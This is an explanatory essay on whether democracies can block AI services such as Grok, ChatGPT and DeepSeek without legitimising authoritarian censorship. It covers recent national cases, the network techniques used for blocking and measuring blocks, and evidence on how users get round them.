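# Can democracies block AI services without normalizing authoritarian shutdown tools?

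## What counts as blocking an AI service

AI services such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek run on their makers' computers, which people reach over the internet through a website or an app. A government that objects to one of these services can try to cut that connection. Since 2023 several governments have done so, or have ordered companies to do it for them, citing the handling of personal data, sexual images made without consent, or national security. Authoritarian governments have a longer record of cutting off websites, social networks and sometimes the whole internet to silence critics, and they use some of the same technical means. The question is whether a democracy can use such means against an AI service without making repression abroad easier to defend or getting used to them at home.

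This became a practical matter in 2026. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that the two countries were the first to block Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). Within two days, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that X, the social network that carries Grok, might face a court order blocking it. In June the United States ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. In September Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) calls a statewide shutdown an extreme scenario but says that if the court grants the injunction, OpenAI might have to change ChatGPT in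 Florida or stop offering some services there.

### Seven measures that go by the name of "ban"

News reports use "ban" and "block" for measures that have little in common beyond a user who can no longer get through.

- A network block is an order that makes internet providers stop their customers from reaching a particular service.
- An internet shutdown is a deliberate cut or slowdown of internet access as a whole, or of major communication platforms, for a population or area.
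- Throttling slows a service until it is barely usable, without cutting it off. Russia did this to Twitter in 2021.
- Geoblocking is a provider's own refusal to serve users who appear to be in a given country. The provider usually judges this from the IP address, the number that identifies a user's connection.
- A withdrawal order tells the provider itself to stop offering a service or model. Internet providers do nothing.
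- App-store removal takes an app out of Apple's or Google's shop for one country. People who already have the app can often go on using it, and the website may still work.
- A ban on government devices keeps public employees from using a service on their work computers or phones.

Three questions separate them: who carries out the cut, how much they cut, and who decided on it.

The first matters most for the comparison with authoritarian states. Network blocks, shutdowns and throttling run through internet providers, so a government can impose them without the targeted service's help. That makes them attractive against an uncooperative provider, meaning a company or operator that serves users in a country but does not answer or obey its regulator. But the government needs legal power over the networks, and the networks need working filters, and both can outlast the case that prompted them.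 A withdrawal order leaves neither behind, but it works only if the company obeys.

On the second question the range runs from a few posts to an entire country's connection. A network block and a shutdown can be the same act. On 16 November Jordan's Public Security Directorate announced a nationwide block of the messaging app Telegram, according to Telecompaper's *Jordan blocks access to Telegram nationwide citing security risks*. One order against one company is a network block, but because so many people talk to each other on Telegram it is also an internet shutdown under the definition above. Blocking a chatbot's own website normally falls short of that, since people can still reach one another. Grok is the awkward case, because it also operates inside X. The order Kendall raised would have been against X, and would have cut a major communication platform in order to deal with a chatbot.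 (Brazil did cut off X in 2024, in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI.)

The third question is who decided. It may have been a court, a regulator, a ministry, an employer or the company itself. Sometimes two of them decided, because an official ordered one thing and the company did something broader.

### The cases

| Case | Who made the cut | What users lost | Who decided | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
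| Italy, ChatGPT (2023) | OpenAI | The service, in Italy | OpenAI, after a regulator's order on data | Geoblocking |
| Italy, DeepSeek (2025) | DeepSeek | The app, but not the website | DeepSeek, then the regulator | App-store removal, then an order to the provider |
| Turkey, Grok (2025) | X | Some of Grok's posts | A court | Removal of content |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines, Grok (January 2026) | Internet providers | Grok's own service; X stayed up | Ministries and regulators | Network block |
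| United States, two Anthropic models (June 2026) | Anthropic | Both models, worldwide | The Commerce Department | Withdrawal order |
| Sweden, ChatGPT and Claude (October 2026) | A government office's IT department | Access from work computers | The same office, as employer | Ban on government devices |

Only one row, the January 2026 blocks of Grok, is a network block, but most of the others were also publicly described as bans.

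Italy's ChatGPT "ban" was an order about data. The regulator, Garante privacy, temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of Italian users' personal data (*ChatGPT*, 2023). The European Audiovisual Observatory records that OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy itself. The order was close to a ban in practice, since a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, but it did not require Italian internet providers to do anything.

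With DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, the regulator itself used the stronger word. The headline of its press release, Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale*, says that it "blocca" (blocks) DeepSeek, while the text announces a limit on data processing by the two companies behind the service. The decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), shows that this cut off little that day. The companies had told the regulator that they had never entered the Italian market, had taken the app out of the Italian stores, and were not subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The regulator found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores but the website still worked, although DeepSeek was limiting new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* explains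 that the regulator took the open website as proof that the companies were serving Italians and that the GDPR therefore bound them.

Turkey's July 2025 order covered several dozen posts in which Grok had insulted President Erdoğan and others, and the chatbot stayed available. The American order differed by restricting access according to nationality. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and an IP address shows a user's location but not their nationality. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, Americans included, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to do so to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The government did not publish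 the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

### Sweden's block on work computers

Perhaps the most misleading headline of the group was Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026). The article was about a rule that, from Monday 26 October 2026, stopped employees of the Government Offices from opening the browser versions of the two chatbots on their work computers. The Government Offices comprise the Prime Minister's Office and the ministries, and have about 5,100 staff according to Intric, a Swedish company that sells them AI software. The rule did not apply to the employees' own phones or to anyone else in Sweden.

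According to Dagens PS's *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026), the Government Offices imposed the block because it wanted staff to use approved services, among them Microsoft's Copilot. Its digitalisation director, Mikael Wettercrantz, warned on the intranet that AI services without a contract could have consequences for information security. The worry had some basis elsewhere in the Swedish state, where an internal review at the transport agency found staff pasting sensitive information into ten different AI tools, as Dolejš reports in *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích*. The tax agency and the agency that runs state youth homes had already set up their own blocks, and the debt enforcement authority was considering one. The Government Offices had restricted DeepSeek earlier.

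Some staff can still use both ChatGPT and Claude through a separate platform, so the office did not object to the models themselves. Dagens PS and Dolejš say the office built this platform, while Intric says the office bought it from Intric. The Swedish measure therefore controls how government text reaches a model, much as an employer might forbid private email accounts for official business.

A ban on government use can also target a company. In March 2026 the US State Department, Treasury and health department joined the military in dropping Anthropic's products after the company and the Trump administration failed to agree on limits to military use, according to The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The health department directed its staff to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini instead. American citizens could still use Anthropic's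 Claude, so this was not a network block either, but the motive was a dispute with the supplier rather than document security.

Rules on what a chatbot may do are even further from blocking. Illinois bars AI from providing mental-health treatment on its own, and New York City's public schools have banned certain generative AI for students. Scribner counts both among the ways American authorities restrict AI, but the services stay online in both cases.

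### Which of these states are democracies

Two measures of democracy are in common use. Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, scores each country from 0 to 100 every year, with up to 40 points for political rights such as fair elections and up to 60 for civil liberties such as free expression. It then rates the country Free, Partly Free or Not Free. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, bases its indices on the judgements of several thousand country experts and sorts states into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. An electoral democracy needs elections that are free and competitive in practice, along with the freedoms of speech and association that make them so. A liberal democracy also needs courts and a legislature that hold the government to the law.

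Freedom House publishes a separate score for internet freedom, but it lowers a country's score for blocking websites, so using that score to decide whose blocks are democratic would be circular.

Freedom House rates Italy, Sweden and the United States as Free. It rates Turkey as Not Free, and V-Dem classes Turkey as an electoral autocracy. The democratic status of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines is contested. Freedom House rates all three as Partly Free, and in recent years V-Dem has scored them close to the line between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy. These are the three states in the table that used network blocks. None of the table's undisputed democracies has ordered its internet providers to block an AI service, though Britain has raised the possibility. Brazil, which Freedom House rates as Free, has ordered such a block on a social network. The evidence on how democracies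 fare with network blocks against AI therefore comes either from states whose democratic status is disputed or from blocks on other kinds of service, so it needs careful interpretation.

### What a defender of blocking has to show

First, a block has to achieve something, which could mean that fewer people use the service, the harm itself declines, or the provider changes its practices. It may do one of these and fail at the others. Malaysia's regulator tied its block to the provider's conduct, saying that access would return once effective safeguards were in place. Users can get around a block, for example with a VPN (a virtual private network, which sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, often in another country). If the people making abusive images are the ones most willing to do this, a block could greatly reduce the number of users but barely reduce the number of abusive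 images. DeepSeek poses a further problem because it publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Blocking its website does not affect those copies.

The defender also has to show that the harm a block causes is acceptable. Most people who use a chatbot are doing nothing wrong, and they lose it too. Some blocks also cut off lawful services that were not the target, which is called overblocking. Courts weigh these harms by asking whether a restriction is proportionate, meaning that it suits its aim, goes no further than necessary, and is not excessive in its effects. Malaysia's regulator called its own measure "preventive and proportionate", but that description does not establish that the measure was proportionate.

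The remaining burden is to show that the block does not strengthen repression, and proportionality does not cover it. A court reviewing one order in one country does not ask whether a government elsewhere will find that order useful as a precedent. Political scientists call the spread of standards of acceptable conduct from some states to others norm diffusion. Courts are also poorly placed to notice normalisation at home, where people come to accept as ordinary a measure they once thought exceptional, because judges consider each order separately and each may look reasonable on its own.

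Jordan's reasons for blocking Telegram show why critics worry. The Public Security Directorate cited blackmail, extremism, illegal content and national security, and said that the ban complied with existing law. A democratic government could have given most of the same reasons. But governments were giving such reasons long before any democracy blocked a chatbot, so the similarity is weak evidence that democracies influenced them. The critics' charge holds only if some government went further, or faced milder consequences for going as far as it did, because a democracy had gone first.

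## Where access to an AI service can be cut

A question typed into a chatbot, such as one sent to Grok through grok.com in a phone's browser, passes through several companies' equipment before an answer comes back, and a government can try to stop it at any of those points.

1. The phone sends the name grok.com to a resolver, a server that looks names up in the Domain Name System (DNS) and returns the matching IP address. Most people use their own internet provider's resolver without knowing it.
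2. The phone opens a connection to that address.
3. The phone and the server agree on encryption. The phone's opening message, the ClientHello, normally contains the site's name in readable form, in a field named Server Name Indication (SNI).
4. The question travels in encrypted form to the server, which passes it to the computers running the model. The answer comes back over the same connection.

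From the fourth step on, the internet provider still carries all the data but can see only the server's address and when and how much data moves. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit that documents censorship, explains that internet providers could once block a single web page, but encryption now forces them to block the whole site. Only xAI can tell a request for a recipe from a request for a sexual image of a real person, so an ordinary network filter cannot allow the first and block the second.

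One way around this limit is to place equipment between the user and the website that impersonates the website, using a certificate the user's device has been set up to trust, and decrypts all the traffic. Employers do this on computers they own. A government would have to get its certificate onto everyone's phone, and anyone who stole the certificate's key could then read people's banking sessions too.

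The standard technical account of these choices is by Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*. They wrote it for the Internet Architecture Board, and it appeared as RFC 7754 in the document series of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards. They divide blocking by where it happens: at the endpoints (the user's device and the service's server), in the network between them, or at a "rendezvous service" that helps one endpoint find the other, such as DNS or a search engine. They judge a block on four criteria:

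- scope, meaning which users it affects
- granularity, meaning what else it takes down
- efficacy, meaning how easily people avoid it
- security, meaning what it does to encryption and trust

They advise that the best way to block a service is to disable it at the server. They also note that governments turn to other parts of the internet when the server's operators refuse. A regulator dealing with an uncooperative provider is in the same position.

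### The name lookup

A DNS block is the easiest to set up, because the internet provider already runs a resolver and only has to change its answer for one name. The resolver can return the address of a page announcing the block or reply that the name does not exist. In March 2023, OONI recorded the first response in Indonesia for ilga.org and the second in Russia for Facebook.

A DNS block affects only people who use the resolver that applies it, and anyone can switch to a public one, such as Google's, in their device's settings. After Malaysia blocked Grok, people still reached the chatbot by changing DNS settings or using a VPN, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026).

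To catch those people, a government can place equipment on the line that watches for lookups of a banned name and sends a forged answer before the real one arrives. China's filtering system works this way, and the most detailed study of DNS blocks on AI services, *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (Berger and Shavitt, 2024), found most of its cases there. For two months in the spring of 2024, Berger and Shavitt queried more than 850,000 resolvers around the world for 61 AI-related domain names and checked whether the addresses returned belonged to the right network. China blocked 14 of the 61. For ChatGPT, 97% of answers from the 124,728 Chinese resolvers were wrong, and many of the false answers for blocked sites were addresses belonging to Facebook, Twitter or Dropbox. Nine of the 14 showed this pattern clearly. The other five mostly produced timeouts, which the researchers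 attributed to their query system, so those cases are less certain.

In Russia, by contrast, no domain name was blocked nationwide. TransTeleCom, one of the largest internet providers, and the Russian university network blocked Meta's site for its Llama models and the homework site Course Hero, but Rostelecom and other big providers did not. Some of TransTeleCom's resolvers switched back and forth between true and false answers. When a state leaves blocking to each internet provider, access to a service can depend on which provider a person uses.

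Encrypted DNS weakens DNS blocking. A phone sends its lookup to the resolver through an encrypted connection, so equipment between them cannot read the name or forge a reply. But if the resolver's operator obeys a blocking order, the user still gets a false answer. A government can order the operators of public resolvers to block the service, or block the resolvers themselves, which breaks every lookup for people who rely on them.

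A DNS block can target some of a company's sites and not others. China blocked chat.openai.com, ChatGPT's address at the time, but not OpenAI's main site, openai.com. However, a DNS block cannot target anything narrower than a domain name, so it cuts off everything under that name, including email.

### The numeric address

Any internet provider can also use its existing routers to drop all traffic to a server's IP address. This blocks even people who have switched DNS resolvers, and encryption does not help them, because routers need a readable address to deliver traffic.

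IP addresses no longer identify services well. A cloud company may put many customers' websites behind the same address, so blocking that address to stop one website blocks the others too. When OONI tested twitter.com in March 2023, all four addresses it received belonged to Twitter. Blocking them would have affected fewer unrelated websites than blocking a chatbot hosted at a shared address, but it would have cut off an entire social network.

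A website can also evade the block. Barnes and colleagues point out that it needs only a new address and one changed DNS record, so the authorities have to keep updating their list. Mistakes in this layer can also spread abroad. In 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube at home by announcing false routes and knocked it out worldwide for about two hours.

### The site name in the opening message

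A server that hosts many websites at one address has to know which site a visitor wants before it can present the right certificate. The visitor's device therefore sends the site's name unencrypted in the SNI field of the connection's opening message. Equipment that inspects these messages can identify and cut connections to banned sites.

This method avoids both weaknesses described so far, since it works whichever DNS resolver the user chose and doesn't block other sites at the same IP address. But it requires inspection equipment on the path of everyone's traffic. Barnes and colleagues note that packets in a large network with many exits do not all pass through one point, so a provider needs many coordinated devices or has to reroute traffic, which is costly and can slow the network.

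An SNI filter still blocks a whole site. In September 2024 the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor notified OONI that it was restricting one page, a Russian-language chart showing which circumvention tools worked. Internet providers blocked the entire data site that contained it. According to OONI, some used DNS blocking, but on most networks the connection failed right after the ClientHello, which indicates a filter acting on that opening message.

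Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) is meant to close this gap. The browser encrypts the real ClientHello with a key that the site's operator has published, then wraps it in an outer message so that an observer sees only a harmless name. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku et al., 2026) describes the method, which became a proposed internet standard in March 2026.

ECH depends on the delivery of keys and on many websites sharing a host, and a determined government can attack both. In practice the keys arrive through encrypted DNS, according to OONI's presentation *Measuring and Understanding ECH Deployment* (2025), so a network that blocks encrypted DNS also disables most ECH. The same presentation describes the hosting company Cloudflare as the main, and perhaps the only, real deployment. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, reports a scan of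 more than 13 million domains that also found extreme centralisation. Putting many websites behind one company helps hide each of them, but it also lets a censor recognise almost all ECH traffic by a single outer name. Russia already blocks ECH connections successfully, according to *Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) in Censorship Circumvention* (Niere, Lange and colleagues, 2025).

If a democracy tolerates ECH, its name filters will become less effective as browsers and hosts adopt the standard, but blocking ECH makes browsing less private even for people who have never used the targeted service.

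### Patterns in the traffic

When the name is hidden, inspection equipment can still use the address and the size and timing of the packets to guess what a connection is for, and in particular to recognise a VPN. This method needs the most processing power and produces the most errors. Barnes and colleagues argue that a well-designed tunnel can look identical to ordinary encrypted traffic, so a filter could stop it only by blocking all encrypted traffic from the site the tunnel hides behind. They add that the tools for avoiding a block improve the longer it lasts.

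Xynou (2026), writing for OONI, describes reports of indiscriminate blocking in Russia. Internet providers there had reportedly begun cutting off downloads from content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to users, after about 16 to 20 kilobytes. The filter works without identifying the site the user wants. Very small pages still load, but most modern websites do not. Providers had also reportedly begun experimenting with whitelisting, which blocks everything except approved services.

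Of these four methods, the ones that stop more people from reaching a service require equipment that inspects more of everybody's traffic. Changing one entry in a DNS resolver leaves little that a government could reuse, but equipment built to detect a chatbot's name in traffic can detect a newspaper's name just as well.

### Points outside the network

Internet providers are not the only companies a government can lean on.

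App stores are the easiest place to cut access, since Apple and Google run the two main ones in most countries and both have offices and revenue to protect. Removing an app needs no new equipment and affects no other service. But the website keeps running, as happened with DeepSeek in Italy, and Android users can install an app from outside Google's store. Search engines can also drop a service from their results, which might hurt an obscure site that people find by searching but does little to a well-known chatbot.

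Payment firms can refuse to process subscriptions. Barnes and colleagues mention cooperation with the finance industry as an alternative to filtering, and it suits some AI cases. AFP reported that by 11 January 2026, when Malaysia announced its block, Grok's image tool had been limited in other countries to paying subscribers. A payment cut would therefore have reached the people using the feature that caused the scandal, while free users would have kept the chatbot. Subscribers who used Grok for something else would also have been affected, and existing subscriptions might have continued until the next bill.

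A cloud company can switch off the servers it rents to a provider. Unlike a block by internet providers, this removes the service worldwide. A country can order it only if the cloud company is within its legal reach, and the same limit applies to orders against the organisations that keep the master records of domain names. Barnes and colleagues describe how American authorities were able to take over the domain names of Rojadirecta, a Spanish website, because the servers holding their master records were in the United States. Few other governments have that option. Moving a large AI service to a new host is probably harder than moving an ordinary website, because the service needs many specialised chips. If a model is open-weight, though, other companies can host copies of it.

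An AI company can also restrict access itself. It can check a user's IP address, the country of their phone number or bank card, and in some cases an identity document. It also sees what the user asks, and it can switch off one feature for one country, which nobody else between the user and the service can do.

Users also get around location checks, at least when the provider applies them lightly. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, among other countries. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's style in the abstracts of scientific preprints. They estimated that ChatGPT had been used in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries. Because scientists who write in a second language have an unusually strong reason to want the tool, the researchers also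 compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and found the same pattern. The study covers one group of skilled users during ChatGPT's first year, so it is weak evidence about the general public.

### Five ways into one service

Blocking one point of access rarely removes an AI service. People can use Grok through its website, its phone app, or X. Software developers can use xAI's developer interface, which lets their programs send questions to the model and receive answers. People can also use Grok through another company's product that forwards their questions to xAI. Their phones then connect only to that company, and if its servers are abroad, a local filter aimed at xAI has no traffic to block.

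The table assumes that the authorities make only the cut named in each row and that users do nothing to get round it.

| Cut | Website | Phone app | Inside X | Developer interface | Another company's product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNS block of grok.com | Cut | Cut if it uses the same name | Works | Works if it has its own name | Works |
| Block of grok.com's IP address | Cut, along with any neighbours | Cut if it shares the address | Works | Cut if it shares the address | Works |
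| SNI filter for grok.com | Cut, whichever resolver is used | Cut if it uses the same name | Works | Works if it has its own name | Works |
| Network block of X | Works | Works | Cut, with the rest of X | Works | Works |
| Removal of Grok from app stores | Works | New installations stop | Works | Works | Works |
| Removal from search results | Works, but harder to find | Works | Works | Works | Works |
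| Refusal by payment firms | Free use works | Free use works | Free use works | Cut for paying customers | Works if the company pays from elsewhere |
| Geoblocking by xAI | Cut | Cut | Cut if xAI includes X | Cut | Works unless xAI restricts its business customers |
| Shutdown of xAI's servers | Cut worldwide | Cut worldwide | Cut worldwide | Cut worldwide | Cut unless the company runs its own copy |

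To close all five routes through internet providers, a regulator would have to list every name the service uses, block X, and then block each product built on the model. China has tried some of this with ChatGPT. Berger and Shavitt found that it blocked Poe and the LMSYS chatbot site, both of which let visitors use ChatGPT among other models, but not a similar site run by the company Vercel. Indonesia and Malaysia did far less. A court order against individual Grok posts depends on X to carry it out. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) treats one such order, in Turkey, as the first censorship of the chatbot.

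### How outsiders detect a block

Governments sometimes block services without announcing it, and internet providers do not always carry out announced blocks. OONI's data is the main public way to check what is blocked. Volunteers install its app, OONI Probe, which tries to load a list of websites over their own connections. The app records which resolver it used, the address the resolver returned, whether the app could connect to that address, whether the encryption handshake succeeded, and what the site returned. A control server on an uncensored network runs the same test, and OONI's software compares the results.

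The result falls into one of four classes. "OK" means the two match. "Confirmed blocked" means the user received a block page, or an address, that OONI already associates with censorship. "Anomaly" means something differed in a way that might be a block. "Failed" means the test itself did not work. Most real blocks are classed as anomalies because a dropped connection doesn't show what caused it. Anomalies also have many harmless causes, such as Wi-Fi dropouts, server crashes, and large websites that send visitors in different countries to different addresses. Even a confirmed result can mislead. One volunteer in Australia produced a confirmed block of the BBC because their device was using a Russian resolver.

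OONI addresses this by comparing many tests from each network to see whether the same failure recurs. Xynou used a month of tests from 547 networks to find that Russian providers had started blocking Telegram by 20 March 2026, before the reported official date. Anyone can make a similar check for a particular website, because OONI publishes a page for each domain showing the number of tests from each country.

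AI services have received far less of this attention. OONI's *Year in Review* lists 25 short reports published in 2025 on new blocks, most of them about social networks and messaging apps and none about an AI service. Much of what gets tested depends on the volunteers' default list, so a country can have plenty of data overall but almost none on a given chatbot. OONI has more than 22 million measurements from 534 networks in Indonesia, but during two weeks in April 2026 it had fewer than ten records for Grok's domain from all countries combined.

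Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) says that 23 countries restrict at least one of five AI addresses, including the United States, Germany, Britain and Canada, but this count rests on thin data. Voidly is a small company that repackages OONI's measurements and also makes a VPN. It labels a country as showing "interference" whenever some tests are anomalous but fewer than half are, with no minimum. The United States and Germany are on the list because of this rule, not because of any blocking order.

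A rule that flags a country after one failed test is more likely to flag countries that are tested more often. Suppose 5% of tests fail for reasons other than blocking. A country with one test then has a 5% chance of being flagged, and a country with 20 tests has a 64% chance. The report's sample sizes are hard to interpret. They never exceed 14, the number of days the report covers, and one sample size of 11 is listed with an anomaly rate of 3.8%, which is impossible with only 11 tests. The sample sizes probably count days on which something looked odd. The one for ChatGPT in the United States is one, which would mean a single such day.

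Very small samples can also produce extreme results. On 30 July 2026, Voidly logged a "critical" block of ChatGPT's old address in Georgia, with a signal value of 100%, based on a single anomalous test. Censored Planet, a research project that probes networks remotely, treats countries with few tests more carefully by combining new results with a prior estimate, as Measurement Lab (2025) describes. If the prior is equivalent to 20 earlier tests with one anomaly, a single new anomaly raises the estimated rate from 5% to about 10%, whereas Voidly's method gives 100%.

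Voidly's results for China are more credible because ChatGPT's address failed every time throughout the two weeks. Claude's never failed, and both results agree with what Berger and Shavitt had found two years earlier. But being able to reach claude.ai does not give people in China a working chatbot, since Anthropic does not offer Claude there. Voidly acknowledges that network tests miss restrictions imposed by the provider. OONI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* warns, conversely, that a site which fails to load may itself be refusing visitors from that country. Testing only one layer also causes errors. Berger and Shavitt's DNS queries showed Google's chatbot, then named Bard, as open in China, while OONI's data showed a block on its IP addresses.

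Some of the data is bad. *Faulty Measurement Detection and Anonymous Credentials at OONI* (2026) describes an unofficial program that sent OONI 200 measurements a minute, all labelled as coming from China. Bad data seems to be a small part of the whole, since only 0.82% of the more than 34.4 million measurements in one check had suspicious timestamps. Measurements sent at that rate could still outnumber the real ones for a website that hardly anyone else tests. OONI is working on a way to verify volunteers without identifying them, but it says cuts in American government funding have put its work at risk.

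Much of the published evidence on the Grok blocks of January 2026 is very weak, consisting of one person trying the service. An AFP reporter in Kuala Lumpur sent Grok prompts on the day of the Malaysian block and got no response. Eight days later, eWeek reported that the chatbot was still running in both Malaysia and Indonesia. Both reports could be right, since access depends on the route, the network and the resolver, and may have changed during the week. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that all three countries had restored access by 26 January, which left about two weeks to collect better data.

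## How many users get round a block

The January 2026 blocks of Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines lasted about two weeks, and there is no count of how many people there kept using it. Better evidence comes from older blocks on social networks, pirate film sites and pornography, and from the trade in access to American chatbots in China. Little of this evidence concerns AI services in democracies, so the kind of service and the kind of state matter in every case below.

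A block can reduce use of the service, reduce the harm the government was targeting, and push users to substitutes where they do the same thing. If the people making sexual deepfakes with Grok had switched to another image tool, use of Grok could have fallen sharply while the number of images stayed about the same. Most studies measure use because it is the easiest of these effects to observe.

### Old blocks and sudden ones

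Most people in China do not try to get past the national filter, even though doing so is fairly easy. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, put the share of Chinese internet users who regularly bought circumvention tools at about 3%. The tools cost between nothing and 25 dollars a month. To test whether cost was the obstacle, they ran an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some of the students free tools for 18 months, left a control group under normal censorship, and recorded which foreign websites the students with free tools visited. Nearly half of those students never used the tools, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

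For four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students with tools to visit Western news sites. These students kept reading after the encouragement ended, and about 23% of those newly exposed paid to keep their access after the experiment. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated what they were missing. The students had grown up without this news, whereas people can see within minutes how useful a chatbot is for writing code or essays, so demand for a blocked chatbot is probably higher than demand for a blocked newspaper.

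Demand for circumvention tools is also higher when people lose a service they already use. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong. According to Hobbs and Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), the block disrupted the habits of millions of people and increased evasion of the national filter. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that by 30 September four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs. Lantern, which makes a circumvention tool, publishes a machine-made extract of Hobbs and Roberts' study. According to that extract, one VPN app rose from rank 1,229 to rank 6 among iPhone downloads in a single day, and the number of people getting past the filter grew six- to sevenfold. Such extracts can contain errors, but the jump in downloads is consistent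 with ChinaFile's report from the time.

Hobbs and Roberts call the result a gateway effect. People who had installed a VPN to look at photographs could now reach everything else the state had blocked, and many joined Twitter and began following political accounts. They suggest the effect is strongest when a government blocks something suddenly and bluntly. A democracy has fewer political pages to hide, but it may well block gambling sites, pirate sites or porn sites that don't check ages. A sudden block of a popular chatbot would teach many people how to reach those sites too.

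The risk of punishment also affects how many users get round a block. The Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that funds circumvention tools, lists a low probability of punishment among the conditions under which sudden censorship backfires. It adds that Apple made evasion harder in 2017 by removing VPNs from its Chinese app store. Brazil tried to deter users directly by setting fines for VPN use when it blocked X in 2024.

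In Ukraine, by contrast, activity on VKontakte fell after the government blocked it, although the vast majority of users could legally and technically have got round the block. VKontakte is Russia's largest social network and was one of the most popular in Ukraine until May 2017, when the president ordered internet providers to block it as part of sanctions on 468 Russian companies. *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* (Golovchenko, 2022) treated the sudden start of the ban as a natural experiment. The ban is one of the closest parallels to a possible block of DeepSeek because a democracy used a network block on a service from a hostile state.

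Users with strong political and social ties to Russia were at least as likely to be affected as those with weak ties. Golovchenko concludes that most people were responding to inconvenience, and that their view of the Ukrainian state made little difference. In a post on the Journal of Politics blog, Golovchenko writes that one of the conditions that matter is whether a similar service remains available. Ukrainians could move to Facebook, where many of them already had accounts. Many chatbot users could also switch, since several companies offer free chatbots with similar abilities.

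In a separate study, Ukrainian analysts working for NATO's strategic communications centre examined more than 300,000 Ukrainian VKontakte profiles. They found that the number of active users had fallen to about a third and that the remaining users had become more closely connected to each other, more radical and more hostile to Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019).

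This could have happened because moderate users left, which would shift the average without anyone changing their mind, or because the people who stayed became more extreme. The first explanation fits poorly with Golovchenko's finding, because it implies that pro-Russian users left at a lower rate than others. However, one analysis measured ties to Russia and the other measured what people posted. Both found that use fell a great deal, but neither establishes how much pro-Russian propaganda Ukrainians still saw across all their sources, which was the harm the government had in mind.

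### Telegram and YouTube in Russia

Russia's attempt to block Telegram is the best-known failure of a network block. A Moscow court approved it on 13 April 2018, after the company refused to hand over encryption keys. Re: Russia's *Following The Ayatollah* describes how Telegram detected which of its IP addresses the regulator had blocked and moved to new ones rented from cloud companies. The regulator then blocked whole ranges of addresses, up to 20 million at one point, which caused widespread outages of unrelated services. Telegram's audience grew faster than before, and the regulator lifted the restrictions in the summer of 2020. The service's monthly users in Russia rose from 7.2 million at the end of 2017 to about 94 million by the end of 2025.

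That growth is weak evidence of how willing Russians were to get round a block. Telegram did most of the evading itself, so many people needed no VPN. The comparison also covers eight years in which the state shut off many of Telegram's rivals. An AI provider that is prepared to keep changing addresses can likewise defeat an address block for its users, but one with offices, staff or paying customers in the blocking country has more to lose by trying.

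Iran banned Telegram at almost the same time and kept the ban in place. About 40 million Iranians used Telegram before the first attempts to block it. In 2021 the state's own statistical centre put the number at about 45 million, a figure unlikely to be exaggerated because the government had reason to want a lower one. The authorities promoted a domestic messenger, Soroush, and made public institutions use it, but an Iranian official admitted in 2021 that only about 2.2 million of its 12.2 million registered accounts were active. Re: Russia argues that Telegram persisted because, after years of earlier blocks, it had come to replace email, news sites, shops and even television in Iranian life, and no alternative offered the same people and channels.

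Russia had better equipment by the time it turned to YouTube, because a 2019 law had required internet providers to install devices that inspect traffic. The state used these devices to slow YouTube down in the second half of 2024. YouTube's monthly audience in Russia then fell from 96 million to 76 million by mid-2025 and to 67.5 million by December 2025, a loss of 30% in about 18 months, according to figures from the audience-research company Mediascope that Re: Russia cites. The true loss was smaller if Mediascope missed some people who connected through VPNs, as it may have. *Social Media in Russia* (Garina, 2025) reports that 27% use VPNs to reach YouTube, while some others have moved to the Russian services VK Video and RuTube.

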